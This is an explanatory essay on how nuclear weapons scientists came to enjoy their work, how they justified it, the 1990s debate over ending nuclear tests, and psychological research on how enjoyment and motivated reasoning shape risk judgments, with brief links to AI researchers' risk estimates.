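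Designers told Gusterson that they felt a letdown after a test, when months of feverish work ended. Some went back to look at the craters their tests had made. After testing ended in 1992, one scientist put a sign on his office door that read "Will work for food", and younger staff were wistful about having missed something important. Their wistfulness is good evidence of socialization, because they had never experienced a test and had learned its value from older colleagues.

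Newcomers also learned a shared vocabulary. Scientists said "device" and never "bomb", and they often used images of birth. Gusterson wondered whether the birth imagery was a way of insisting that their work was really about life. When he asked, they replied that people describe any creative process this way. That is a fair answer, since writers often talk about their books in similar terms. The vocabulary is better evidence that the scientists belonged to a group than that they had a hidden motive.

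### Control over the test and trust in deterrence

Gusterson's most ambitious argument is that tests gave the scientists confidence in deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. He told Dreifus that a designer who builds a bomb, predicts what it will do and sees the prediction come true feels, "I'm in control of this." Each success strengthened the group's assumption that nuclear weapons are controllable in competent hands. The scientists extended this sense of control to the political and military setting in which governments held the weapons. In his book, he calls the tests a "symbolic simulation" of "the system of deterrence itself" (quoted in MIT Technology Review). The tests resemble deterrence in that experts handle an enormously destructive force and it does only what they intend.

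This would be poor reasoning, because a successful test shows that the designers understood the physics of their bomb but can't show how a frightened government will behave in a crisis. Gusterson placed the process "at a deep unconscious level", and added that in the end scientists just like to do experiments.

This makes the argument hard to check, but the end of American testing in 1992 allows a partial check. If tests had kept up the scientists' trust in deterrence, that trust should have weakened once they stopped. Yet in his talk, long afterward, Gusterson said that the scientists still had faith that the situation could go on indefinitely. Perhaps computer simulations had taken over the role of tests, as they had in training. A simpler explanation is that the scientists' trust had never depended on testing and came from the decades without a nuclear war.

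Gusterson arrived at the laboratory afraid of the bomb and had bad dreams about nuclear war. He told Dreifus that he gradually absorbed the scientists' ease with the bomb, and the dreams stopped. The laboratory had not chosen him for being calm, and he had never designed or tested anything, so neither selection nor technical mastery can explain the change. Living among people who were not afraid may have been enough. But the Cold War also ended during those years, and many people who had never been near Livermore probably stopped dreaming about nuclear war too.

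### "A source of binding energy"

Gusterson called the scientists' passion for invention "a source of binding energy", borrowing the physics term for the energy needed to pull an atomic nucleus apart. Paul Loeb, who reviewed the book for MIT Technology Review, describes this passion as something that could hold the scientists together even when outsiders questioned their mission.

In 1982 police arrested more than a thousand protesters at Livermore's gates, according to Gusterson's essay for the Institute for Advanced Study. The laboratory carried on, but this doesn't show that a love of invention held it together. Hostility from outside can unite a group on its own, and the staff also had financial reasons to stay, including salaries and mortgages.

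Better evidence comes from the 1990s, when American and Russian weapons scientists began to meet. In *Re-Imagining Russian Nuclear Weapons Scientists*, when Gusterson asked a Los Alamos scientist what it was like to see his counterparts for the first time, the man banged the table and exclaimed, "they're just like us!" A Livermore scientist met a Russian who had worked on the same series of bombs and lasers, and said it was like working with his brother. He said they had a "similar excitement about the science" and got into equations right away. A senior Russian scientist described a joint experiment in which the data at first seemed lost. When the figures appeared on the screen, everyone cheered, and he could not tell who was Russian and who was American.

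These people came from different countries, shared no security clearance, and had spent their careers preparing weapons for use against each other's cities. Their shared work seems to have been enough for them to become friends quickly, though it helped that the Cold War was over and American money was paying for much of the Russians' research. Gusterson writes that during the arms race the two groups had spoken of each other with antipathy, so their common love of physics had not outweighed loyalty to their governments.

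The bond among colleagues seems not to have extended to discussing ethics. Gusterson asked every scientist he interviewed about the ethics of the work, and they repeatedly told him he was lucky to be talking to them, because their colleagues did not think about it. He concluded that the scientists did think about ethics, but that the laboratory gave them no place to discuss it together. Some may have been flattering themselves in front of an interviewer, but if most were sincere, belonging to the group had not removed their doubts, and each thought the others had none. That belief can discourage warnings about danger, because people who expect to be alone in a worry have good reason to keep it private.

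### From fireballs to simulations

The anthropologist Joseph Masco, who studied Los Alamos, was interested in what scientists could see and feel of the bomb itself. In *Nuclear technoaesthetics* (2004), Masco describes a period of above-ground tests from 1945 to 1962, one of underground tests from 1963 to 1992, and a third, from 1995, in which scientists relied on simulations and smaller experiments. (The copy of his abstract on the website Zendy swaps the labels of the first two periods.)

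In the first period, scientists felt the heat of the flash and then the blast wave. In the second, they observed the explosion through a moving needle and a crater. By the third, scientists at Los Alamos could walk around inside a three-dimensional image of an explosion, in a room called the Cave. Masco argues that as scientists experienced the bomb less directly, it became easier to treat weapons research at the laboratory as normal and unpolitical. They came to judge the bomb by the "aesthetic pleasure" of its simulations and materials science rather than by what it could do as a weapon.

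If Masco is right, the end of testing brought the work closer to pure technical pleasure, because it removed the physical reminders of what the weapons were for. He also points to how the scientists talked after testing ended. Foreign Policy In Focus quotes his examples of weapons that "get sick", have regular "checkups" and undergo "autopsies". These terms describe the bomb as the fragile body that needs protection. A former deputy director of the weapons programme at Los Alamos called the new field "weapons gerontology" and said it was far more challenging than designing new weapons.

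Still, seeing an explosion did not always put people off. Of Gusterson's three witnesses of above-ground blasts, one was delighted and only one stopped working on weapons. According to Kirkus Reviews, an enthusiastic hydrogen bomb designer told Rosenthal that his one regret was never having seen such a test. After 1992, work at Los Alamos brought stress as well as pleasure. McNamara found a great deal of stress among people who had to certify every year that ageing weapons would work but could no longer explode one to find out.

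*Desert Modernism* (2004) describes Masco's 1997 tour of the Nevada Test Site with a guide who had spent 35 years there making detonation mechanisms. Masco writes that the man's commentary constantly showed his pleasure in the technology, the unlimited resources and the race against a real enemy. The guide had once removed the detonating mechanism from a device, put it in the boot of his car and driven away, which held up a multimillion-dollar test until he was confident that the test would succeed.

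So a man who loved the work was willing to stop it in front of anxious colonels, but he was protecting the success of the test. The dangers he described on the tour were rattlesnakes and the Soviet Union, and when Masco asked about radioactive fallout, he said it was before his time. His enjoyment of the work may have had little to do with this omission, since he was retired and was showing the public around on the site's behalf.

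### How far the identity reached

Three other books help test whether Gusterson's picture holds elsewhere. In May 1984 the reporter William Broad spent a week living with a group of young Livermore designers who wanted to turn nuclear explosions into beams that could destroy missiles. In *Star Warriors* (1985) he describes men in blue jeans who worked six or seven days a week, often all night. The laboratory had recruited some of them in their teens, according to Interview's *Reporter William J. Broad spent a week with the scientists*. They borrowed an advertising slogan to joke that Livermore's bombs were how to "send the very best".

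The excitement resembles what Gusterson found three years later. But according to Kirkus Reviews (1985), the young men also dreamed of starting million-dollar businesses, which does not suggest a lifelong attachment to the laboratory. The reviewer thought Broad's open opposition to the programme hurt the book. A week is also too short to see whether anyone changed.

Paul Loeb's *Nuclear Culture* (1982) is about Hanford, which made plutonium but did not design bombs. Most of the workers who came in 1943 did not know what they were producing. Their challenge was the practical problems of building reactors, and that first generation "loved their craft", according to an essay in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1986). The essay describes a "culture of silence" in which people did not raise the most important questions, or even recognise them. Pride in the work spread through the town of Richland, where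 the high school teams were called the Bombers and had a mushroom cloud on their uniforms. Steve Stalos quickly became unwelcome in the area after he discovered that radioactive waste was leaking into the soil and went public.

Hanford suggests that a strong group can form around ordinary engineering, without elite physics or the drama of a test. But the towns depended entirely on the nuclear industry, and Phillips (1987), in *The Stunning Record of Our Nuclear Culture*, thought this dependence was enough to explain why dissent was rare. Anyone who criticised the plant threatened the neighbours' jobs. The New York Review of Books praised Loeb as a listener but called his book careless, and complained that he lumped serious dangers together with minor ones.

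Rosenthal found the most evidence against a laboratory-wide identity. One Los Alamos physicist told her that stars and bombs are much alike, "but you don't get to design a star", but many of his colleagues were unimpressed by such talk. According to a passage in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Work Atmosphere*, the physicist John Manley thought designing weapons was about as exciting as designing a new toothbrush. A young engineer at Sandia turned down what was otherwise a dream job because he would have had to work with "bombheads", people who liked the bomb and encouraged one another's devotion to it.

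The enthusiasts were a fairly small group inside much larger institutions. Designers told Rosenthal that their culture was important, but they could define it only by good work habits and the rule "Don't Slip a Shot", meaning that nobody should fall far enough behind to risk delaying a test. Those who could not stand the pressure usually found jobs elsewhere in the same laboratory. This selection would make a design group look more united than it was, because the people who disliked the work had left.

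It is also hard to separate selection from socialization in the town. In a passage from the Los Alamos Study Group's *Community Life*, a Unitarian minister in Los Alamos told Rosenthal that most people there believed every problem had "a technological fix". He attributed this belief to genes, early childhood or later training, so his explanation allows for both.

Many employees did not agree on whether they were weapons workers. Rosenthal asked three members of a small Sandia group how much of their work, which involved firing shock waves at materials, was related to nuclear weapons. The technician said three-quarters, and a recently hired PhD said about 5 per cent. An older colleague insisted that it was all basic research, though he supposed that someone might call it all weapons work because Sandia paid for it. All three worked on the same projects, so their answers, reprinted in the Los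 Alamos Study Group's *Personal Ambivalence*, differed because of how they chose to think about the work.

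## How did weapons scientists justify their work, and were the reasons sincere?

The weapons scientists at Livermore repeatedly gave Gusterson the same few reasons for their work, and most seem to have believed them. But people can sincerely believe a reason that had little to do with their choice, so the scientists may still have been rationalizing.

### The reasons they gave

The most common reason was deterrence. In his public talk, Gusterson says the scientists thought they were making devices that forced countries to behave themselves. One scientist felt proud of saving millions of lives by preventing a third world war. According to *At Peace With The Bomb*, an essay by a career insider who never designed a weapon, most staff at the weapons laboratories thought deterrence was enough to justify their careers.

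When Gusterson asked weapons scientists whether anyone would ever use the weapons they worked on, they answered, "No, of course not." Some argued that this made nuclear weapons better than conventional ones, since napalm and land mines maim and kill people, while a weapon built to deter a war need not hurt anyone. Most also thought that Western countries were stable and rational enough to own nuclear weapons but that Iran, Iraq and North Korea were not, so it would be wrong to do the same work there.

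Paul Brown, a manager at Livermore, defended the work in *Ethics and Nuclear Weapons Research* (1989). He wrote that most of the weapons scientists he knew were there as much to do something important for national security as to solve extremely complex physical problems. He thought the weapons' role was to "buy time", in a colleague's phrase, until political and social solutions arrived, and he did not expect them to bring a lasting peace. He also thought that stopping the research would make the world less stable. He pointed out that voters kept choosing a strong defence, but admitted that this justification was more populist than ethical.

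These reasons depend heavily on the judgment that nuclear war is very unlikely. If it is not, the comparison with napalm fails. Brown wrote that each year without a major war between the superpowers added to the evidence for deterrence, and by then there had been 43 such years. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even with a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war every year, the world would have had about a 65 per cent chance of getting through 43 years without one.

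Certainty that nobody will use the weapons is also hard to reconcile with deterrence. Brown quotes the political scientist Joseph Nye, who argued that nuclear weapons deter nobody if people believe there is no chance they will be used. A scientist could avoid the contradiction by believing the chance of use was small but real, but "Of course not" is a stronger claim than that.

### "My colleagues don't think about it"

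Some scientists told Gusterson that they thought about ethics but their colleagues did not. They can't all have been right about their colleagues, and Gusterson thought they made this mistake because the laboratory had no place for them to discuss ethics.

Others took the silence among colleagues to mean that they gave the ethics of their work little thought. In a passage of *Nuclear Rites* that the Los Alamos Study Group reproduces, Donald King says most Livermore employees had never thought much about the morality of their work. Debra Rosenthal says that at Los Alamos and Sandia the ethics of the work was "never a topic of conversation". But Rosenthal would also have heard no such conversations if people were keeping their doubts to themselves, as Gusterson believed.

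Livermore scientists did have one place to talk about nuclear ethics, a series of meetings that began around 1985 after several Catholic scientists at the laboratory persuaded the bishop of Oakland to hold them. The bishop paid for the meetings at first, and a University of California institute took over later. Brown reports that almost 100 people attended the seventh, held at the laboratory in December 1988. Michael May, a senior Livermore scientist, welcomed them by saying, "We have all come here to worry about nuclear weapons together." Some attendees came from churches and universities, and the laboratory had more than 8,000 employees, so Gusterson's finding probably still holds for most of the staff.

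Without such discussion, scientists never hear objections to their reasons from the people who know the work best. The main critics most employees encountered were the protesters at the gates. Brown wrote that passing them made him and his colleagues consider the ethics more thoroughly, and that this strengthened their convictions. They may have examined their reasons and found them sound. But people who rehearse a defence against hostile strangers also tend to become more confident in it, whether or not it is sound.

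### Learning to talk about nuclear war

*Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) describes how Carol Cohn's thinking changed while she was among people who justified nuclear weapons for a living. In the summer of 1984 she attended a two-week workshop for 48 college teachers, taught by defence intellectuals, civilians who work out how to deter or fight a nuclear war. She then spent a year at their university centre, attending lectures, interviewing students and learning the specialised language.

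At first the language appalled her. A "countervalue attack" meant incinerating cities, and "collateral damage" meant dead people. A "clean bomb" released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. Yet she liked many of the men, whom she found charming, funny and decent.

Then she learned to speak as they did, calling submarine-launched cruise missiles "slick'ems" and ground-launched ones "glick'ems". "Talking about nuclear weapons is fun", she wrote, and nearly everyone she observed enjoyed it, hawks and doves alike. Part of the pleasure came from knowing something few people know, and decoding the acronyms absorbed her like a puzzle. As she became fluent, she grew less afraid of nuclear war and could talk about the weapons for days without thinking about the people they would burn.

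She first asked her questions in ordinary English, but the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she switched to their vocabulary, they gave her long, detailed answers, but she could no longer express her own concerns. Anyone who spoke of "peace" sounded like a soft-headed activist. The nearest acceptable term was "strategic stability", which referred to the balance of weapons.

Cohn concluded that more vivid words would not solve the problem, because strategists reasoned about weapons and left people out. She quotes an argument that a country which strikes first can end up worse off than its victim. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and it takes two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo. If one country fires everything, it destroys 500 enemy missiles and has none left. The other country still has 500, so by this count it is ahead, although a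 thousand nuclear explosions have devastated it.

The calculation is useful for its purpose because a government that expects to lose its missiles by striking first has less reason to strike, which protects the people the calculation leaves out. It becomes dangerous when analysts forget that they left those people out.

Cohn's account is good evidence that a sceptic can pick up the experts' calm within a year and enjoy doing so. It doesn't show that the vocabulary was the cause, since she was also meeting famous officials, staying in luxurious rooms and getting used to the subject. Her fear may have faded much as Gusterson's bad dreams stopped at Livermore. She studied people who planned for nuclear war, and bomb designers may have thought about the weapons differently. In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals—Revisited* (2025), Colleen Larkin, a researcher on nuclear strategy, still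 finds Cohn's study highly relevant.

### Moral disengagement

In *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (2002), the psychologist Albert Bandura explains how people do harm without thinking badly of themselves. He argues that people usually refrain from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it. But this self-condemnation works only when something activates it, and people can prevent that through eight mechanisms of what Bandura calls moral disengagement. These mechanisms can be compared with what weapons scientists and strategists said and did.

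| Mechanism | What a person does | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Links the harmful act to a worthy purpose | A Livermore scientist believed he was saving millions of lives |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives the harm a bland name | Strategists called human deaths "collateral damage" |
| Advantageous comparison | Compares the act with something worse | Scientists said that napalm and land mines were less ethical |
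| Displacement of responsibility | Leaves the decision to an authority | Brown quoted a priest who said laboratories will push technology and politicians should decide |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Treats a share of the work as too small to matter | A Sandia physicist with a new PhD called about 5 per cent of his group's work weapons-related, while a technician said three-quarters |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | Ignores the harm or plays it down | Cohn forgot for days about the people the weapons would kill |
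| Dehumanization | Stops seeing the victims as people | Some designers, in Gusterson's reading, treated bodies as "a set of components" |
| Attribution of blame | Holds the victims responsible | No clear case at Livermore, where Gusterson found little passionate hostility to communism |

Seven of the eight have a plausible match, but the examples come from different people in different jobs, and nobody has shown that one scientist used them all. Some people also did the reverse. A building maintenance supervisor at Los Alamos, who had never seen anything resembling a bomb, told Rosenthal that he was a weapons worker because the laboratory could not run without him. The Los Alamos Study Group reprints her account.

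A more serious difficulty is that a true and honest reason can look exactly like disengagement. If nuclear weapons prevent a world war, the proud scientist had a good moral reason for his work, but we can't tell from Bandura's list whether they do. Dahl and Waltzer (2018) object in *Moral disengagement as psychological construct* that people whom Bandura calls disengaged may be thinking hard about morality and reaching conclusions that researchers dislike.

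The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton and the sociologist Eric Markusen made a much harsher comparison in *The Genocidal Mentality* (1990). They compared the people who designed nuclear weapons and planned for their use with the professionals who had served the Nazi genocide, and argued that ordinary people in both groups protected themselves in similar ways. One was psychic numbing, a reduced ability to feel. Another was what Lifton called doubling, in which a person forms a second self that does the work while the everyday self goes on feeling humane. Nazi doctors took part in killings, however, whereas the American designers said they were preventing them, and no nuclear war has followed from their work. The diagnosis is also hard to disprove, because a scientist's calm can be taken as numbing and his warmth toward his family as doubling. Nye had already complained in 1986, in a passage Brown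 quotes, that critics who spoke of a disease of "nuclearism" were inventing theories about their opponents' motives instead of answering their arguments.

### A test for rationalization

Moral rationalization means finding reasons for a choice already made on other grounds, then mistaking them for the reasons behind it. By that definition, many of the Livermore scientists were not rationalizing their decision to take the job, because they told Gusterson they had come for the atmosphere, the teamwork and the equipment. They thought the work was right because of deterrence, and people can want a job for one reason and think it right for another. A surgeon may love operating and also believe, correctly, that operations help patients.

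It is harder to say whether the scientists would have thought the work right if they hadn't wanted to do it. One test is whether the conclusion changes when the stated reason disappears. A scientist who is building a bomb because Germany may build one first should at least reconsider when Germany surrenders. Conversely, if the reason stays the same but a scientist changes their conclusion as soon as they stand to gain from doing so, the gain probably mattered more than the reason.

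The test can mislead, because someone with several good reasons for a conclusion can lose one and still be right to keep the conclusion. New evidence may also arrive at the same time as a new incentive. And a person who gives up a demand in a negotiation may still think it was right.

The deterrence justification is hard to test this way. According to Gusterson, the laboratories still have roughly as many weapons scientists as they had during the Cold War. But Russia kept its nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, so the reason for deterrence had weakened without disappearing. The laboratories' claim that they needed nuclear tests is a better case.

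### Were nuclear tests indispensable?

Opponents of a ban on nuclear testing changed their main argument twice without changing their conclusion. The physicist Frank von Hippel traces the sequence in *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*. From about 1961 to 1978, opponents mainly argued that the Soviet Union could hide small explosions in huge underground caverns. After the Carter administration set out to solve that problem with Soviet help, they mainly argued that untested warheads would become unreliable. In 1990, as the Cold War ended, the weapons laboratories began to stress warhead safety as a reason to keep testing.

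This looks as if the conclusion came first and the reasons were found later, but von Hippel favoured a test ban, and his history covers a public debate in which different people argued at different times. The laboratories had also given several reasons at once. In October 1987 the Livermore managers George Miller, Paul Brown and Carol Alonso told Congress that tests kept the stockpile working, allowed new designs, showed how weapons systems stood up to nuclear explosions, and guarded against Soviet surprises.

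Their *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture, and the Role of Nuclear Testing* examined whether inspection, non-nuclear experiments and remanufacture could keep the weapons reliable without nuclear tests. Their answer was a qualified yes for the short term and "a definite 'no'" for the longer term. One-third of the designs deployed since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems, and in three-quarters of those cases a test had revealed the problem. Two recent warheads had produced smaller explosions than experienced designers predicted, and nobody could explain why. Without tests, the designers' judgment might decay in as little as three to five years. Better laboratories and computers could slow this loss, they wrote, but not stop it.

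Ray Kidder, the Livermore weapons designer who dissented publicly, reached the opposite conclusion in the same month. His report, *Maintaining the US Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), examined problems with 14 designs that supporters of testing often cited. He found that these problems had little if any relevance to the weapons then in the stockpile. He argued that those weapons were robust enough for the country to rely on remanufactured copies without nuclear testing.

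Six members of Congress had asked the laboratory for Kidder's help, and the director agreed and gave him the information he wanted. A physicist who had spent 26 years at Livermore also offered "possibly heretical conclusions" about testing in Physics Today in 1983, and Brown wrote of a few physicists who openly criticised the laboratories. So Livermore tolerated some dissent, at least from experienced staff, while its management kept telling Congress the opposite of what these critics said.

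In 1992 Congress suspended nuclear testing but allowed up to 15 more tests before a permanent halt in 1996. The laboratories asked for all 15, with six for Livermore, six for Los Alamos and three for Britain. Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, was a lawyer with no background in nuclear weapons. Her staff were astonished when she said she needed to learn more before agreeing.

She called a meeting in Washington on 17 and 18 May 1993. The laboratory directors brought a full-size model of a nuclear weapon, cut in half, to teach her how it worked. To their dismay, she had also invited Kidder, von Hippel and the physicist Sidney Drell, according to Gusterson's essay for the Institute for Advanced Study. Von Hippel writes in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019) that the law allowed a safety test only for adding a specific safety feature to an existing warhead. The only new feature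 on offer was an explosive for submarine missiles that was less likely to go off in an accident, and the Navy had already refused it. The laboratories also did not seem to have specific worries about the reliability of any weapon.

Gusterson interviewed ten people who attended the meeting, including O'Leary. Their accounts differ, but all agree that it went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon, one director offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests in return for the same resources as before. Von Hippel remembers that this was Al Narath, the director of Sandia. President Clinton sided with O'Leary against the defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and announced in July that the weapons were safe and reliable.

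The directors' position changed when the funding did, with no new experiment between the request for 15 tests and the offer to do without them. The laboratories also had a lot to lose, since some officials thought Livermore was redundant after the Cold War, and an official review recommended that it concentrate on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Clinton did not declare all three laboratories essential until September 1995, Physics Today reported that year.

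Part of this has an innocent explanation. The money paid for powerful lasers, X-ray machines and supercomputers, which gave designers information they would otherwise have got from tests. The directors may also have been making the best of a test ban they were unlikely to prevent, since the president and large majorities in Congress favoured one. If Narath made the offer, as von Hippel recalls, it came from the head of the laboratory that did not design the nuclear explosives. But Miller and his colleagues had written in 1987 that no amount of preparation would prevent a loss of confidence. By Gusterson's account, Livermore built agreement among its staff on the opposite view in only a decade.

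The new view has lasted. In late 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) discusses how hard it was to tell whether he meant explosive tests. In May 2026 his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said there was no need for them (Salem, 2026).

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reports by Ray Kidder*, Kidder wrote in Nature in 1997 that the government's plans for the programme that replaced testing had serious flaws, and that remanufacturing proven weapons would be better. He had recommended remanufacture ten years earlier, when the laboratories were still insisting on tests. His position stayed the same after the politics changed, as we would expect if he believed his stated reasons.

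The claim that nuclear tests were indispensable therefore looks like a rationalization. The motive seems mainly institutional, since the laboratories were at risk and their directors asked for resources. Their offer is little evidence of how much designers enjoyed testing. Still, the replacement programme gave scientists new machines and hard physics problems, and carefully copying old warheads would have given them fewer of both. Scientists who love physics might well prefer the replacement programme without noticing that this was the reason.

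### Whether motives matter

Deterrence may prevent wars even if a scientist believes in it because it makes an enjoyable job feel honourable. The protesters had motives too. The evidence on whether deterrence works comes from crises, accidents and the decisions of governments, not from the designers' feelings.

Paul Loeb, who reviewed *Nuclear Rites* for MIT Technology Review, strongly believed that the designers were wrong to think America had no other course and were "blinded by their investment in their work", though he accepted that they might be right. He complained that Gusterson drew on theorists who doubt that anyone can say whether the scientists or the protesters were right. Loeb thought the duty to avoid causing pain gave both sides a common standard, but he admitted that the scientists would reply that their weapons prevent pain. Judging them by that standard therefore depends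 on whether deterrence works, which could not be settled by Gusterson's interviews.

Loeb's complaint is partly fair. Respecting people's accounts of themselves does not require treating their arguments as equally good, and Kidder's argument on nuclear testing has held up better than the managers'. But an anthropologist can explain how a community came to share a belief without deciding whether it is true.

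Motives matter more when outsiders cannot check the argument. Anyone can read about deterrence and form a view, but in 1987 the evidence on warhead reliability was largely secret and most of the people qualified to judge it worked for the laboratories, so members of Congress had to decide whom to trust. By asking Kidder for a second report, they got an argument from someone who had the same access to the evidence but reached a different conclusion.

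## Does enjoying an activity change how people judge its risks?

Experiments give moderate support to the idea that people see less risk in things they feel good about. Psychologists changed how favourably people saw a technology, or how interesting they found a task, and measured the effects. A weapons scientist's career doesn't allow this comparison, because nobody can rerun it without the enjoyment. However, the participants in the experiments were mostly students and online volunteers, who had no part in building the technologies they judged.

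### The affect heuristic

People tend to believe that useful technologies are safe and that dangerous ones are of little use. In reality, the more dangerous legal activities probably tend to be more useful, because societies usually ban dangerous activities that bring little benefit.

The affect heuristic is one explanation for this mistake. According to this theory, people use their feeling that a technology is good or bad (their "affect") as a mental shortcut for judging both its risks and its benefits, so someone who likes the technology rates its risks low and its benefits high.

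*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments that tested the theory. In the first, 54 psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies, including bicycles, pesticides and explosives. Of these students, 28 had 5.2 seconds for each item, after which the computer beeped until they answered. The other 26 had no time limit. Under the theory, people in a hurry should rely more on their feelings, so their risk and benefit ratings should be more strongly opposed.

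For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between the students' risk and benefit ratings, where −1 means perfectly opposed and 0 means unrelated. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it. The researchers also calculated the correlation across items for each student, and time pressure had a weaker effect there. The average was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, and the difference was only borderline significant.

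The second experiment is closer to the question about enjoyment. At the University of Oregon, 213 students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each one, and then rated them again. Each text came in four versions, which said only that the benefits were high, the benefits were low, the risks were high or the risks were low. The high-benefit text on nuclear power described an almost unlimited supply of electricity that did not depend on foreign oil, and did not mention accidents or waste.

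After reading about high benefits, the students on average lowered their estimates of risk for all three technologies, although they had learned nothing new about risk. Information about risk also changed their ratings of benefit. After they read that nuclear power was safe, its average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and its benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02. But contrary to the theory's prediction, reading about low benefits did not make nuclear power or food preservatives seem riskier.

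Individual students were much less predictable than the averages. In about half of the cases, the text shifted the rating it was meant to shift. In those cases, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45 per cent of the time, stayed the same 31 per cent, and moved the opposite way 23 per cent.

### A larger replication

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They used the original texts and published their analysis plan in advance. The table gives the average change, on the ten-point scale, in the rating of whichever quality, risk or benefit, the text did not discuss.

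| What people read | Rating the text did not discuss | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| The risks are high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| The risks are low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| The benefits are high | Risk | −0.62 |
| The benefits are low | Risk | −0.14 |

Three of the four results match the theory. The theory predicts that the low-benefit text will raise perceived risk, but again it did not. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may sense that a technology with few benefits is unlikely to be very dangerous. They did not repeat the time-pressure experiment, so the evidence for that result still comes from 54 students.

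The third row is the most relevant to a laboratory because it shows that people lowered their estimate of a technology's danger after reading only good things about it. The fall of 0.62 points is modest, but it came from reading one paragraph, and someone who works on a technology hears good things about it for years.

Neither experiment proves that feelings caused the change, as Efendic and colleagues acknowledge. People may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". They might also reasonably infer, without relying on feelings, that a very useful technology is carefully regulated.

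Both experiments also changed what people knew about a technology, and neither involved people who enjoyed working on it. Technical pleasure is a feeling about a problem, and a designer can love the physics of a bomb while hating the thought of nuclear war. The affect heuristic could explain the calm at Livermore only if the good feeling spread from the problem to the product. The nearest evidence comes from the replication, where Americans in a more pleasant mood showed a slightly stronger tendency to trade risk off against benefit. This hints that a good feeling from one source can affect judgments about something else, but the researchers only measured mood and did not control it.

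### Motivated reasoning

Weapons scientists had decades to think about the dangers of their work, so a mental shortcut that people use in a hurry may not explain much of what they believed. Motivated reasoning, however, can survive careful thought. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed experiments on people who wanted to reach a particular conclusion. She argued that they search their memories for facts and rules that support it, and do not notice that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion. For example, a student who hopes to do well may remember past successes more readily than failures.

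This has a limit, because people also want to feel that they are being rational. Kunda argues that they believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". If they can't find a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, they accept the unwelcome conclusion.

Her experiments on caffeine show both the bias and the limit. She gave people an article saying that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of it were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men who consumed a lot were not sceptical, so knowing more arguments in favour of coffee does not explain the women's doubts. The women were also sceptical only when the article described the health risks as serious, which suggests that people doubted the research when it threatened them personally.

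In a later experiment, Kunda and a colleague asked people to assess the methods of a study linking caffeine to a disease. Heavy consumers found fewer strengths in the study when its finding was that caffeine made the disease worse. Light consumers did the same when the finding was that caffeine slowed the disease. Although these assessments were biased, everyone still recognised that some parts of the study were stronger than others.

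Weapons designers could not persuade themselves that a bad design would work, because a nuclear test would have exposed the flaw. They were much freer to believe what they wanted about deterrence. People are also free to choose among widely different estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, since there is no agreed method for calculating it. A researcher who wants to continue an exciting project can find respectable arguments for a low estimate. The caffeine experiment suggests that the bias works in both directions, so someone who has built a reputation on warnings can also find arguments for a high one.

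Expertise does not seem to remove the bias. Dan Kahan, who studies how people's values affect their reading of evidence, says in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that some researchers have found expert scientists prone to it at least sometimes. Thinking harder does not always remove it either. Kunda describes a study on raising the legal drinking age to 21, in which the people who cared most thought harder about the arguments on both sides but also came up with a larger share of objections to the arguments they disliked. Their opinions were more extreme to begin with, though, which could explain the objections.

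In several experiments, people who knew they would have to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions and stereotypes. In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, this worked only if they knew before they saw the evidence. If the same holds in an AI lab, a researcher who learns at the start of a project that outsiders will question the risk estimate should weigh the evidence more carefully than one who finds out at the end. But the people in these experiments mostly had no preferred answer, unlike a researcher with a favourite project.

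In the caffeine experiments, people wanted the research to be wrong because it threatened their health. Enjoying a job could create a similar wish, but so could needing to pay a mortgage or protect a professional reputation. Motivated reasoning explains how such a wish can distort a risk judgment, whatever its source.

### Interesting problems and dull checks

Enjoyment could weaken safety by making routine checks harder to do well, even if it didn't change how people judge risks. In *Bored by Interest*, Shin and Grant (2019) tested whether a fascinating task makes people perform worse on a dull one afterward.

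Researchers gave 255 American undergraduates ten minutes to find 15 YouTube videos. Some had to look for mathematics tutorials, which was dull. Others looked for household tips, which was moderately interesting, and the rest could look for the most enjoyable videos on the site. Each student watched one video for five minutes. Then half the students copied names and numbers from a phone book, and half played Little Alchemy, a popular game about combining elements.

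Students copied an average of 37.4 phone-book entries correctly after the moderately interesting search and 25.7, or 31 per cent fewer, after the very interesting one. Those who had done the very interesting search attempted no fewer entries but copied them less accurately. They also reported more boredom (4.96 compared with 4.09 on a seven-point scale). Students who played the game next scored about the same whatever they had done first.

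But students who began with the tedious mathematics tutorials had 24.5 correct entries on the phone book, no better than students who began with a very interesting task. Those who began with a moderately interesting task did best. A manager would therefore not get more careful checking by making the main work boring.

Shin and Grant found a similar pattern among 105 salespeople at a department store in Seoul, whose supervisors rated them on six tasks such as selling, managing stock and handling returns. Those who found their favourite task moderately interesting did better on their other tasks than those who found it extremely interesting or not very interesting. The survey cannot establish the cause, because a salesperson might, for example, love selling because they are good at it and bad at everything else.

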